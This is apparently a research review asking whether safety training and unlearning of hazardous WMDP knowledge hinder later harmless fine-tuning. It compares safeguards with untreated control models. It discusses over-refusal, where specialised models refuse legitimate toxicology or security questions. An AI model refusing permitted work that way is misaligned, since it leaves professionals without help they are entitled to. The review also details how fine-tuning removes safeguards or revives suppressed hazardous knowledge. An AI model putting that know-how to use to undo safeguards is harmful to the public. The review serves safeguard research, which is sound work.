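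Scoring also needs care. Qi and colleagues tested an early version of TAR on the WMDP biology questions and got the expected 25% accuracy with the standard prompt, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. On harmless tasks, a similar mistake could make a model seem unable to learn when it has only changed how it writes its answers. Counting refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would help.

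Testing three models (the safeguarded one and two controls) on four tasks with three training methods gives 36 combinations. If each combination needs ten runs to search configurations and five further runs, the study needs 540 fine-tuning runs. That is feasible for a model with a few billion parameters but hardly feasible for one with 400 billion. Researchers who have to cut runs would do better to drop a task or a training method than to drop the controls or the repeated runs, because the result would cover less but still be reliable enough to be useful.

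### Does the safeguard survive harmless training?

A safeguard might leave fine-tunability intact only because fine-tuning removes the safeguard. *GradShield* (2026) cites extensive evidence that training on ordinary tasks makes models refuse less often and give more unsafe answers. It also cites research in which as few as 100 unusual examples selected from harmless datasets could push a model towards harmful behaviour.

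Removed knowledge can come back in a similar way. The TAR model had resisted some attacks with harmful data, but Qi and colleagues largely restored its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by fine-tuning it on its retain set, the text whose content the safeguard was supposed to leave alone.

Researchers should therefore measure the safeguard again after every harmless fine-tuning run. The test should use harmful requests if the safeguard works by refusal, and questions on the forbidden subject if it removes knowledge. A safeguarded model that learns immunology as well as the control does but loses its protection passes the fine-tunability test, yet is of little use as a safeguarded model. The test must also be identical before and after fine-tuning, since *GradShield* also warns that small choices in evaluation can change safety scores considerably.

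### What current benchmarks score

Two recent benchmarks test how well safeguards survive changes to a model's weights. Neither of them scores harmless learning.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, it tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful, among those that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. This condition excludes attacks that make a model compliant but incompetent. The experiments therefore measure usefulness by the score on a subset of 560 MMLU-Pro questions.

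The researchers cite a correlation to justify relying on a single test, MMLU-Pro. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on each of their tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of cases. But this doesn't show how often those abilities collapse while the MMLU-Pro score stays fairly high. Qi and colleagues found a roughly similar case, in which TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, the older version of the test, from 65.7% to 55.0%, and its score on the mathematics test GSM8K from 74.4% to 4.8%.

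Testing only a model's general ability, or only its performance after fine-tuning, misses damage that the other test would catch. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, includes harmless fine-tuning, both full and with LoRA, as a form of accidental tampering. It measures how much less safe each model becomes and whether general ability suffers, but not how well the model learns what the harmless data were meant to teach. The paper on T-Vaccine, one of the defences in the benchmark, judged usefulness only by performance after fine-tuning on particular tasks. TamperBench then found a steep drop in general ability before any such fine-tuning.

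The second benchmark, which Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) introduced in *TamperTest*, follows a model throughout an attack. It fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 500 steps and tests it every 100. Safety is the error rate on the WMDP biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The benchmark multiplies the two at each point and adds up the results over the run:

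$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Dahlgren and Muhamed prefer the tamper resistance integral (TRI) to a single test at the end because a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is harder to attack than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish with the same score. They multiply safety by capability at each moment before adding the results, so that being safe at one moment and capable at another doesn't raise a model's score.

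The idea is sound, but the data are too limited to support some of the comparisons. Each test has only 100 questions, so the choice of questions alone could throw a single score off by up to about ten points. The undefended model is also Llama 3.1 8B, while the defended ones are based on the earlier Llama 3 8B. The best defended model scored 0.321 and the undefended one 0.316, and the change of base model might fully explain a gap that small.

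Other evaluations do measure harmless learning. The usual experiments on harmful fine-tuning report accuracy on tasks such as GSM8K, and train-before-test compares models by what they can do after training. *No Second Run* plans to release its fine-tuning data so that others can measure how much a base model gains from identical training. But the harmful fine-tuning experiments rely on easy or distant tasks, and the other two methods were designed to compare ordinary models. No standard benchmark yet seems to combine safeguarded models, untreated controls and near-domain tasks.

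Such a benchmark may not take much work to build. Dahlgren and Muhamed designed theirs so that users can swap in other data and tests. If immunology papers replaced the harmful text and an immunology exam replaced the general tests, a model would score better on the same integral by learning the subject quickly while keeping its safeguard. TamperBench already fine-tunes models on harmless data and searches over settings, but its search selects the settings that do the most harm to safety. It would need held-out questions on the harmless task and a second search for the settings that teach the model most, since a legitimate user would want those.

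## Does ordinary safety training make a model harder to specialise?

Ordinary safety training probably does little harm to later learning on tasks far from anything dangerous, but the evidence is thin. This is partly because developers usually combine safety training with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests instead of just continuing a text, and with preference training for helpfulness. Most experiments compare a base model with an "instruct" version that has had all of this post-training, so they can't show which part caused any difference.

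### The alignment tax

Post-training can make a model worse at some things, an effect known as the "alignment tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this effect to Askell and colleagues in 2021. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining text into the preference training reversed much of the decline. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study that found similar declines. The best remedy in that study was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model.

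All of these are losses of release performance, and so is the "instruction-tuning tax" in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), which instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in stages. The model's score for filling gaps in existing code stayed in a narrow band and finished below the initial 79.40.

*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) tested something a little closer to learning. It blended the weights of base and instruct models in different proportions and measured how well each blend learned a task from a few examples in the prompt. The best blend beat both originals by a few percentage points. But learning from a prompt changes no weights, so a model could get worse at it after post-training and still respond normally to fine-tuning.

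### Base and instruct models as starting points

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, fine-tuned instruct models directly and found that this often made them worse. They trained the models on 2,000 high-quality examples from a general instruction dataset and tested them on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge. Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 68.0 to 65.7. Of the 13 models in the main comparison and the appendix, seven got worse and six improved.

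They then tried training the base model on the same data and adding the resulting change in weights to the instruct model:

$$W_I^{+} = W_I + (W_B^{+} - W_B)$$

Here $W_B$ and $W_B^{+}$ are the base model's weights before and after fine-tuning, and $W_I$ is the instruct model's weights. The method is possible because the two versions have the same structure and nearly the same weights. It raised Qwen3-4B's score to 69.4. All 13 models improved on their original scores, and 11 did better than with direct fine-tuning. The instruct models could therefore benefit from the data, even when training them directly on it did not work well.

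However, this was a difficult test for the instruct models because their developers had already trained them extensively to follow instructions. Another 2,000 general examples may have added little, and may have replaced good habits with slightly worse ones. The difference was smaller on a task where the models had more to learn. Wu and colleagues trained four models that can read images on 10,000 questions about charts. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B rose from 30.9% to 79.9% with direct fine-tuning and to 80.6% with the base model's update. Across the four models, direct fine-tuning achieved between 84% and 101% of the gain from using the base model's update.

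Their medical experiment includes the most relevant comparison here, between a base model and an instruct model trained on the same data. They trained both versions of Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA on 1,000 examples of medical reasoning and evaluated them on five medical tests. The last column excludes one test, from MMLU-Pro, which distorts the average because the base model scored only 13% on it and guessing would give about 10%.

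| Llama-3.2-1B | Average of five medical tests (%) | Average without MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base, before fine-tuning | 29.54 | 33.65 |
| Base, after | 30.09 | 34.46 |
| Instruct, before | 32.20 | 33.95 |
| Instruct, after | 31.35 | 33.20 |
| Instruct with the base model's update | 34.90 | 36.73 |

The base model gained slightly and the instruct model lost slightly, whichever average one uses, but which model had the higher final score depends entirely on the MMLU-Pro questions. The changes from direct fine-tuning are all below one point and could easily be due to chance. A half-point gain in the control is also too small a basis for calculating retained gain.

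Other developers have found instruct models to be good starting points. *Intern-S1* (2025), which describes a model for scientific work, compared base and instruct models in small-scale experiments. The results were similar in one case and better for the instruct model in another, perhaps because its post-training had already improved its coding. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) also recommends an instruct model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, partly because repeating the post-training would be expensive. It warns against reasoning models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, which it says adapt less well to a new field.

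Language projects can also combine the two. *Soro* (2026) describes a Tajik chatbot made by continuing a model's pretraining in Tajik, instruction-tuning it, and then blending in weights from Google's Gemma 3 instruct model. The paper tested blends in which Gemma contributed between 5% and 90%. This method teaches a model the language first and adds general post-training afterwards, but the tests don't show which starting point learns Tajik faster.

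So the choice between base and instruct depends on the task and the data. If there are few examples and they resemble what the instruct model already does well, fine-tuning it directly may not improve its performance or may make it worse. With a new task and thousands of examples, the instruct model seems to learn about as well as the base model. Users who see poor results can try the method of Wu and colleagues, which needs no more training than direct fine-tuning, if the developer has released the base model. Qwen3-32B, for example, has no public base version.

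### Refusals without the rest of post-training

None of these comparisons isolates safety training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) come much closer in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained base models on the same 52,000 instruction examples, adding 0, 1,000, 5,000 or about 7,700 refusals of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned these models on harmless data, either Alpaca (general instructions) or SAMSum (16,000 messenger-style conversations with summaries).

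Hsiung and colleagues studied how well refusals survive fine-tuning. They draw no conclusion about learning, but their tables include the scores needed to draw one. GPT-3.5 graded the Alpaca-trained models' answers from 1 to 10, and the SAMSum score measures how much the summaries' wording overlaps with that of reference summaries.

| Model | Alpaca, no refusals | Alpaca, 7,700 refusals | SAMSum, no refusals (%) | SAMSum, 7,700 refusals (%) |
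|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 5.96 | 40.21 | 51.02 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.75 | 6.36 | 50.74 | 52.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 5.64 | 50.35 | 51.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.45 | 5.35 | 49.52 | 50.82 |

The models with refusals did better in six of the eight comparisons and were behind by 0.02 and 0.10 on a ten-point scale in the other two. Refusals probably don't help a model summarise conversations, and the large gap for Llama-2-7B seems peculiar to the version without refusals, which also scored about 40% in two related runs. But if refusals seriously damaged later learning, these comparisons would probably show at least some sign of it.

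The refusals also did not consistently reduce general ability before this fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B's score fell from 6.93 to 6.68, while the other three models improved slightly. The survey on trustworthiness defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss, which seems too strong.

These results warrant caution for several reasons. Hsiung and colleagues don't report summarising scores from before the fine-tuning, so readers can compare final scores but not gains. Training on Alpaca lowered every model's general score, so Alpaca is a poor test of learning. The models trained to refuse also saw more training examples in total. Neither task is close to a dangerous subject, and the models learned to refuse by imitating examples, without any preference training.

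The BECON experiments, however, provide some evidence that ordinary safety training does make a model harder to specialise. Llama-2-7B with plain safety training finished about six points below the non-immunized model on the maths benchmark GSM8K. Mathematical ability may be more easily damaged than summarising, or the safety training may have been harsher.

### Why post-training might get in the way

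If instruct models sometimes learn less, one possible reason is that post-training makes their answers too uniform. That would matter most for reinforcement learning, which needs varied answers to choose from. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, one trained on a set of worked mathematics solutions twice and the other 32 times.

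The overtrained version looked slightly better, solving 15.8% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt, against 15.2% for the other version. But allowing several attempts raised its score by only 11.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the other. Its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, was 0.024 instead of 0.184. During later reinforcement learning, the overtrained version improved much less, both on mathematics and on other tasks. Its gradients, which set the direction and size of each weight update, were larger, yet its weights moved less overall. Blending its weights with the base model's helped restore its ability to improve.

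This is good evidence that a model can lose variety and fine-tunability together, and that a benchmark score can hide both losses. It is much weaker evidence about safety training. Training on the same solutions 32 times is extreme, and Liu and colleagues did not test preference training, which may or may not narrow a model's answers as much. The Intern-S1 team also worried about diversity, but found the final performance acceptable when they started from an instruct model and finished with reinforcement learning.

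Alternatively, long training may make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. Springer and colleagues tested this by pretraining small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and then adding random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pretrained for longer, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Even with the best learning rate for each model, those pretrained longest did worse on two of the new tasks.

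Ordinary safety training probably adds little to this problem by making training longer. Hsiung and colleagues' 7,700 refusals probably come to a few million tokens, around a millionth of Llama 2's pretraining data. Safety training might increase sensitivity in some other way, but Springer and colleagues varied only the length of pretraining, so their results don't show whether it does.

A third explanation is that models tend to return to their earlier behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, saved copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning. They trained later copies to imitate earlier ones (backwards) and earlier copies to imitate later ones (forwards). Training backwards was easier in every case, though sometimes only slightly. For Llama-2-7B trained on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards.

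In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on a much smaller number of unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers were the safest at first, but they also lost their safety fastest. The researchers argue that this happens because the pretraining dataset is so much larger than any used afterwards that a small disturbance tends to push the model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

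Wu and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues' work to explain why instruct models are hard to fine-tune. When they trained Qwen3-8B, the instruct version began with a 22.6% higher loss than the base version and gradients over three times as large, which they interpret as resistance from its instruction-following habits. But Ji and colleagues found a pull towards pretraining, which should affect a base model too. That pull is a better explanation of why safety training wears off than of why it would block a new skill. The instruct version also started with a higher loss but reduced it by more than the base version did, and by the end the gap was only 2.4%, so it was still able to learn.

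### Refusals in specialised models

Refusals that carry over into a specialised model can lead to over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A toxicology assistant might refuse to say what dose of a painkiller damages the liver, or a security assistant might refuse to explain how a piece of malware spreads, even though doctors and network administrators need this information.

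Harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals. A Llama-2-7B model trained on 7,700 refusals gave harmful answers to 3.3% of test requests before it was fine-tuned to summarise conversations, and to 29.7% afterwards. If the fine-tuning data include answers to alarming but legitimate questions, they may also directly train the model to answer such questions. Refusals would then be most likely on questions the data don't cover, such as those about a rare poison or a new type of attack.

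That is an inference, though, because neither Wu and colleagues nor Hsiung and colleagues counted refusals of harmless questions after fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues' medical tests would be a poor way to find such refusals, because a model may answer a multiple-choice question about poisons and still refuse when a doctor asks the same thing in ordinary words. To find them, the developer of a medical or security model would need a set of legitimate questions that sound alarming and call for free-text answers.

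Xue and Mirzasoleiman, whose work on reasoning models is discussed below, mention two kinds of remedy for over-refusal: editing the model after safety training, and changing how it generates answers. Either might take fewer resources than more fine-tuning, but a remedy that works for a general assistant may not work for a model used by toxicologists.

### Safety training after specialisation

Some developers specialise a model first and do safety training afterwards, and here the evidence of harm is much stronger. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen instruct model that other researchers had trained to reason at length. That training had greatly improved its reasoning but also made it far more willing to answer harmful requests. Huang and colleagues then fully fine-tuned it on 1,000 safety examples for five passes.

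The experiments used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. SafeChain includes a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on a mathematics competition, a set of mathematics problems and a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
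| Original Qwen instruct model | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B, then DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B, then SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but left it less accurate than before the reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by seven points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests. On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science questions by eight points and did not improve safety at all. A third, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only one point with SafeChain, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss in accuracy was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so the style was already familiar.

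Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but later work suggests that much of it comes from the training method. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) also used DirectRefusal, on three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning again damaged the models' reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did but kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight losses in some cases and gains in others.

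Their explanation is that refusing is a simple behaviour, which a model can learn through a very small change in its weights. Full fine-tuning changes the weights in many more directions than it needs to, and some of those changes interfere with reasoning. Their finding that LoRA worked well even at rank 1, where each added matrix is a single row or column, supports this. But LoRA did not avoid the damage when they tried it on an ordinary instruct model. They argue that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning, so even a small unnecessary change can disturb it. If so, LoRA might protect a specialist model with a narrow skill, such as sorting patients by urgency, less well than it protects a reasoning model.

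Other researchers have changed the data or the algorithm. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists one method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and then applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The paper defines the safety tax as how far reasoning performance falls from its level just before safety training.

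By that definition, the safety tax measures how much a model forgets, not how well the safer model would learn afterwards. It still matters to people who specialise models. A hospital that fine-tunes a model and then restores its refusals could lose some of what the model gained from fine-tuning, so it should test the model again after the last stage of training. Finding out whether fine-tunability has also suffered would require training both the safer model and the original reasoning model on a further task.

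### An experiment that would settle more

A better test of ordinary safety training would create several versions of one base model, with the same total number of examples at each stage. The following comparisons would separate effects that most studies combine:

| Versions to compare | What differs between them |
|---|---|
| Base model and a version with harmless instructions only | Instruction tuning |
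| Harmless instructions only, and the same with 7,700 examples replaced by refusals | Refusal data |
| Preference training for helpfulness only, and the same with some pairs replaced by safety pairs | Safety preferences |

Researchers would then fine-tune every version on contract review and toxicology, repeating the runs and tuning the learning rate separately for each version. They should include reinforcement learning, where a loss of variety would do the most damage, and count refusals as well as correct answers. If refusals interfere only with neighbouring subjects, the versions should differ on toxicology but not on contract review. The experiment would take a moderate amount of computing for small models. Hsiung and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight GPUs for the stage that combines instructions with refusals.

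## Does unlearning dangerous knowledge hinder later learning in related fields?

Unlearning puts neighbouring subjects at greater risk than safety training does, because it targets what a model knows, while safety training mostly changes how the model responds. Unlearning often damages the model's knowledge of those subjects. Few studies have tested whether it also makes them harder to learn afterwards, though the results on distant subjects are fairly reassuring.

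### How the main methods work

Most unlearning is itself a kind of fine-tuning, and the methods differ mainly in how they worsen the model's performance on the forget set.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. It runs ordinary training in reverse, so that each step makes the forget-set text less likely. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe a version called gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set:

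$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

Each $L$ is the usual prediction error. The first term has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the total by making the forget-set text even less likely, and a model pushed too far loses its fluency. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that LLMU, an early method built on gradient ascent, reduced one model's score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible.

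Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set text, $\pi_\theta$, with the probability that the original model gave it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

At the start, the ratio is 1 and NPO's updates are as strong as gradient ascent's. As the text becomes unlikely, the ratio and the updates both approach zero. The constant $\beta$ controls how quickly the updates weaken.

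Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced, works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. The developer picks one layer of the network and draws a random direction $u$, which stays fixed. Training then pushes the layer's activity on forget-set text towards a large multiple of $u$, and holds its activity on retain-set text close to what it was:

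$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{retain}}) - M_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the activity at the chosen layer (the full formula averages over tokens), $c$ sets how far to push it, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect the rest. Training changes only three layers. Whenever the subject comes up, the later layers receive oversized, meaningless activity that they can make little use of. Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it produces.

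### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The WMDP benchmark, which most of this research uses, has 3,668 four-choice questions in its published version. Its developers did not want to publish dangerous information, so the questions cover knowledge one step away from it, such as methods for reconstructing viruses. They wanted unlearning to remove this intermediate knowledge and keep basic biology and computing. They did not try to unlearn the chemistry questions, because they doubted the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

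RMU reduced the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on computer security, where guessing would give 25%. The effect on neighbouring subjects shows up in the sections of MMLU, the broad test of knowledge:

| MMLU questions | Before RMU (%) | After RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
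| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| Computer security | 65 | 45 |

The model's score on MMLU's virology questions fell to the level of guessing, although the questions are introductory and the developers had hoped to preserve performance on them. This drop barely affects the overall MMLU score because virology makes up about 1% of the test. The loss in college biology is much less certain because it amounts to seven questions out of 144.

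Unlearning can also damage related knowledge when the subject removed isn't dangerous. In the WMDP paper's experiments, using RMU to remove international and professional law lowered the model's score on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered its econometrics score by only about four points. Because the damage to related subjects varies so much, a developer would have to measure it for each subject.

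NPO seems to do wider damage than RMU. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tested models on the WMDP chemistry questions, a neighbouring subject they had not been made to unlearn. On two kinds of task, the RMU model scored about the same as the original and the NPO models scored lower. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that NPO and gradient difference also changed models' answers about unrelated subjects. It attributes this to the methods mostly adjusting the last layers, which contribute to every answer.

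Some harmless questions touch on dangerous subjects. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether migraine can suitably be treated with Botox, which is both a medicine and a potential weapon. The researchers also replaced wrong answers in ordinary MMLU questions with terms common in the forget set. The right answers stayed the same, but some unlearned models began to answer at random, even on abstract algebra. This suggests that the models react to vocabulary as well as to dangerous content.

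These are all losses of release performance, and a virologist would certainly notice them. But a model that has lost its knowledge of virology could still relearn it quickly.

### Learning after unlearning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison with an untreated control in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. They unlearned the WMDP subjects from Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned it separately on each of six harmless tasks: school mathematics, sorting news, judging film reviews, resolving pronouns, comparing the meaning of sentences, and spotting duplicate questions.

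The control reached an average accuracy of 82.5%, the RMU model 82.4% and the NPO model 80.3%. RMU therefore caused no measurable loss on these tasks. The NPO model scored lower on all six, by 1.2 to 4.0 points, which looks like a small but real loss.

However, all six tasks are far from biology and hacking, and most are easy. Wang and colleagues also trained every model until its accuracy stopped improving, so a model that learned more slowly would look just as good. They don't report accuracy on the tasks before fine-tuning, so we can't calculate retained gain.

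They repeated the test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The protected models averaged slightly higher than the control on five of the tasks. On mathematics they scored between 55 and 57, while the control's score is listed as 0.75. This was probably meant to be 75%, since Qi and colleagues measured 74.4% for the same model without any fine-tuning. If so, every protected model scored about 19 points below the control on the only hard task, and the table's averages hide the gap because they count the control's score as less than 1%. If the error lies elsewhere, there may be no loss.

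Two arXiv searches turned up no study that compared how well unlearned and untreated models learn a subject close to the one removed. One search covered unlearning followed by harmless fine-tuning, and the other covered retraining unlearned models on biology or medical text. The searches were not exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

*The WMDP Benchmark* reports the closest experiment. The researchers applied an early version of their unlearning method to Mistral-7B, then trained the model on computing text until its error levelled off. The body of the paper calls this text the retain set, which covers harmless topics such as databases and operating systems, but a figure caption calls it the forget set. The researchers tested only whether the hazardous knowledge came back, which it did. They did not compare how well this model and an untreated one learned the computing text.

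The missing test would not be difficult to run. The WMDP release includes a set of general biology papers that were collected as a retain set but not used. Researchers could fine-tune an RMU model, an NPO model and a control on those papers, and test each on new biology questions at several points during training.

Retained gain would be misleading here because the RMU model starts so far behind the control. If a virology course raised both models to 60% on MMLU's virology questions, the RMU model's retained gain would be about 450%. Most of its improvement would be recovered knowledge, and some of the hazardous knowledge might return too.

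### Why harmless training brings knowledge back

This return of knowledge is well documented. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the RMU model scored 32% on the WMDP biology questions before fine-tuning. While it was being fine-tuned on the six tasks, none of which involved biology, its score averaged 58%, close to the original model's 64%. They also used NPO to make another model unlearn a set of BBC news articles. Its score for reciting the articles word for word fell from 58.4 to 2.5, then rose to 57.3 after training on pronoun puzzles.

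*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) got a similar result with general web text. Training on it for 100 steps was usually enough to restore the lost biology score completely. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) calls this benign relearning. Deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge also tend to succeed quickly. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found this for a range of methods.

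The usual explanation is that these methods suppress knowledge without deleting it. RMU's developers suspect that their own method does this, because it changes only three layers of the network.

Lee and colleagues showed that a model can retain much of what it learned even when its outputs no longer show it. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they taught both models Korean, the first learned it much faster than the oracle. A model trained from scratch to imitate the oracle learned Korean at about the oracle's speed.

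Such leftover knowledge is the central difficulty in protecting fine-tunability near a restricted subject. It makes the safeguard fragile, but it probably also helps legitimate users teach the model the subject quickly. RMU's developers had a version of this problem during unlearning. They had planned to protect general biology by putting biology papers in the retain set, but RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, because text close to the forget set tended to teach the model what they were trying to remove.

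Researchers disagree about which harmless data restore the most unlearned knowledge. In BLUR, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on text with three degrees of similarity to the forget set. For WMDP, these were closely related text, general college biology, and meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler. They concluded that text on more closely related topics restores more of the knowledge.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that this comparison was unfair because the larger datasets gave the model more training steps. When each model was trained for the same number of steps and scored at its best point, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. When the subject to be forgotten was Harry Potter, even the filler worked about as well.

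They think the form of the sentences matters more. To test this, they took a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of the authors. Fine-tuning it on other facts about those ten, such as their birthplaces, did little to restore their names. Fine-tuning it on questions that used the same wording to ask for other authors' names restored the forgotten names after a few steps.

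This is good evidence about formulaic facts, but it less clearly applies to virology, which a model learns in pretraining from thousands of differently worded texts. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which training on related topics can revive knowledge because it moves the weights in a similar direction, but that account also covers only knowledge acquired through fine-tuning.

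The disagreement affects which users should face restrictions. If topic matters more, the risk is concentrated among people who fine-tune in neighbouring fields, and protecting the safeguard means restricting them. If form matters more, training an economics tutor on multiple-choice questions might revive as much unlearned knowledge as training an immunology model on papers, and a restriction on biology would burden the wrong people.

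### Blocking the return without blocking the learning

If an unlearning method prevented fine-tuning from restoring any knowledge of virology, the hazardous part would stay suppressed, but a medical school could not teach the model the harmless part. An ideal method would block relearning of only the hazardous part, and several groups have made partial progress toward this.

Wang and colleagues' method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty to the unlearning objective:

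$$\min_\theta \; \ell_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, \ell(w \circ \theta;\, D)\big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2$$

$D$ is a harmless dataset and $w$ is a number that multiplies the model's output. The penalty is large if scaling the output slightly up or down would change the error on $D$ much. A small penalty means that, in this one respect, training on $D$ would hardly pull the model in any direction, so later harmless training should disturb the unlearning less. Wang and colleagues used school mathematics as $D$ and then tested all six tasks:

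| Zephyr-7B | Average accuracy on six tasks after fine-tuning (%) | WMDP biology before fine-tuning (%) | WMDP biology, average during fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.5 | 64 | 63 |
| RMU | 82.4 | 32 | 58 |
| RMU with ILU | 82.3 | 32 | 35 |
| NPO | 80.3 | 48 | 53 |
| NPO with ILU | 81.2 | 44 | 44 |

With RMU, the penalty kept almost all of the hazardous knowledge suppressed and lowered accuracy on the new tasks by 0.1 points. With NPO, accuracy rose slightly. The protection also carried over to tasks not used in the unlearning. So for distant tasks, it seems possible to block the return of knowledge without blocking learning. ILU is also fairly quick. On Llama-3-8B it took about two hours of training, compared with 15 minutes for plain NPO and five days for TAR, which starts from an unlearned model.

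This may work less well in near domains. When Wang and colleagues used the forget set itself as $D$, the protection was weaker. They attribute this to a conflict between the two parts of the objective, because one is meant to raise the error on that text and the other may lower it. Immunology lies between school mathematics and the forget set, so some of the same conflict would probably occur there.

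Yoon and colleagues instead change the forget set, rewriting each question in many different forms before unlearning. This sped up forgetting, reduced how much of the knowledge later returned, and did less damage to the model's other abilities. The rewriting should also be easy to combine with other methods. But they measured those abilities at release, so the effect of rewriting on later learning is unknown.

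Lee and colleagues try to delete the knowledge outright. They first unlearn it, and then use distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The unlearned model no longer displays the hazardous knowledge, so the new model has nothing to copy. Starting from a blank network is expensive, so their method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

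$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. Damaging the model more makes the knowledge harder to recover, but repairing the model then takes more computing. In small experiments, the strongest setting protected the model about as well as leaving the knowledge out from the start, and used 60 to 80% as much computing. A developer who faced repeated deletion requests might have to repeat this computation each time.

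On a more realistic model, Gemma-2-2B, UNDO lowered the MMLU score by almost 5%. Lee and colleagues think this is because they had the resources for only a very short distillation, using text equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but they haven't demonstrated it.

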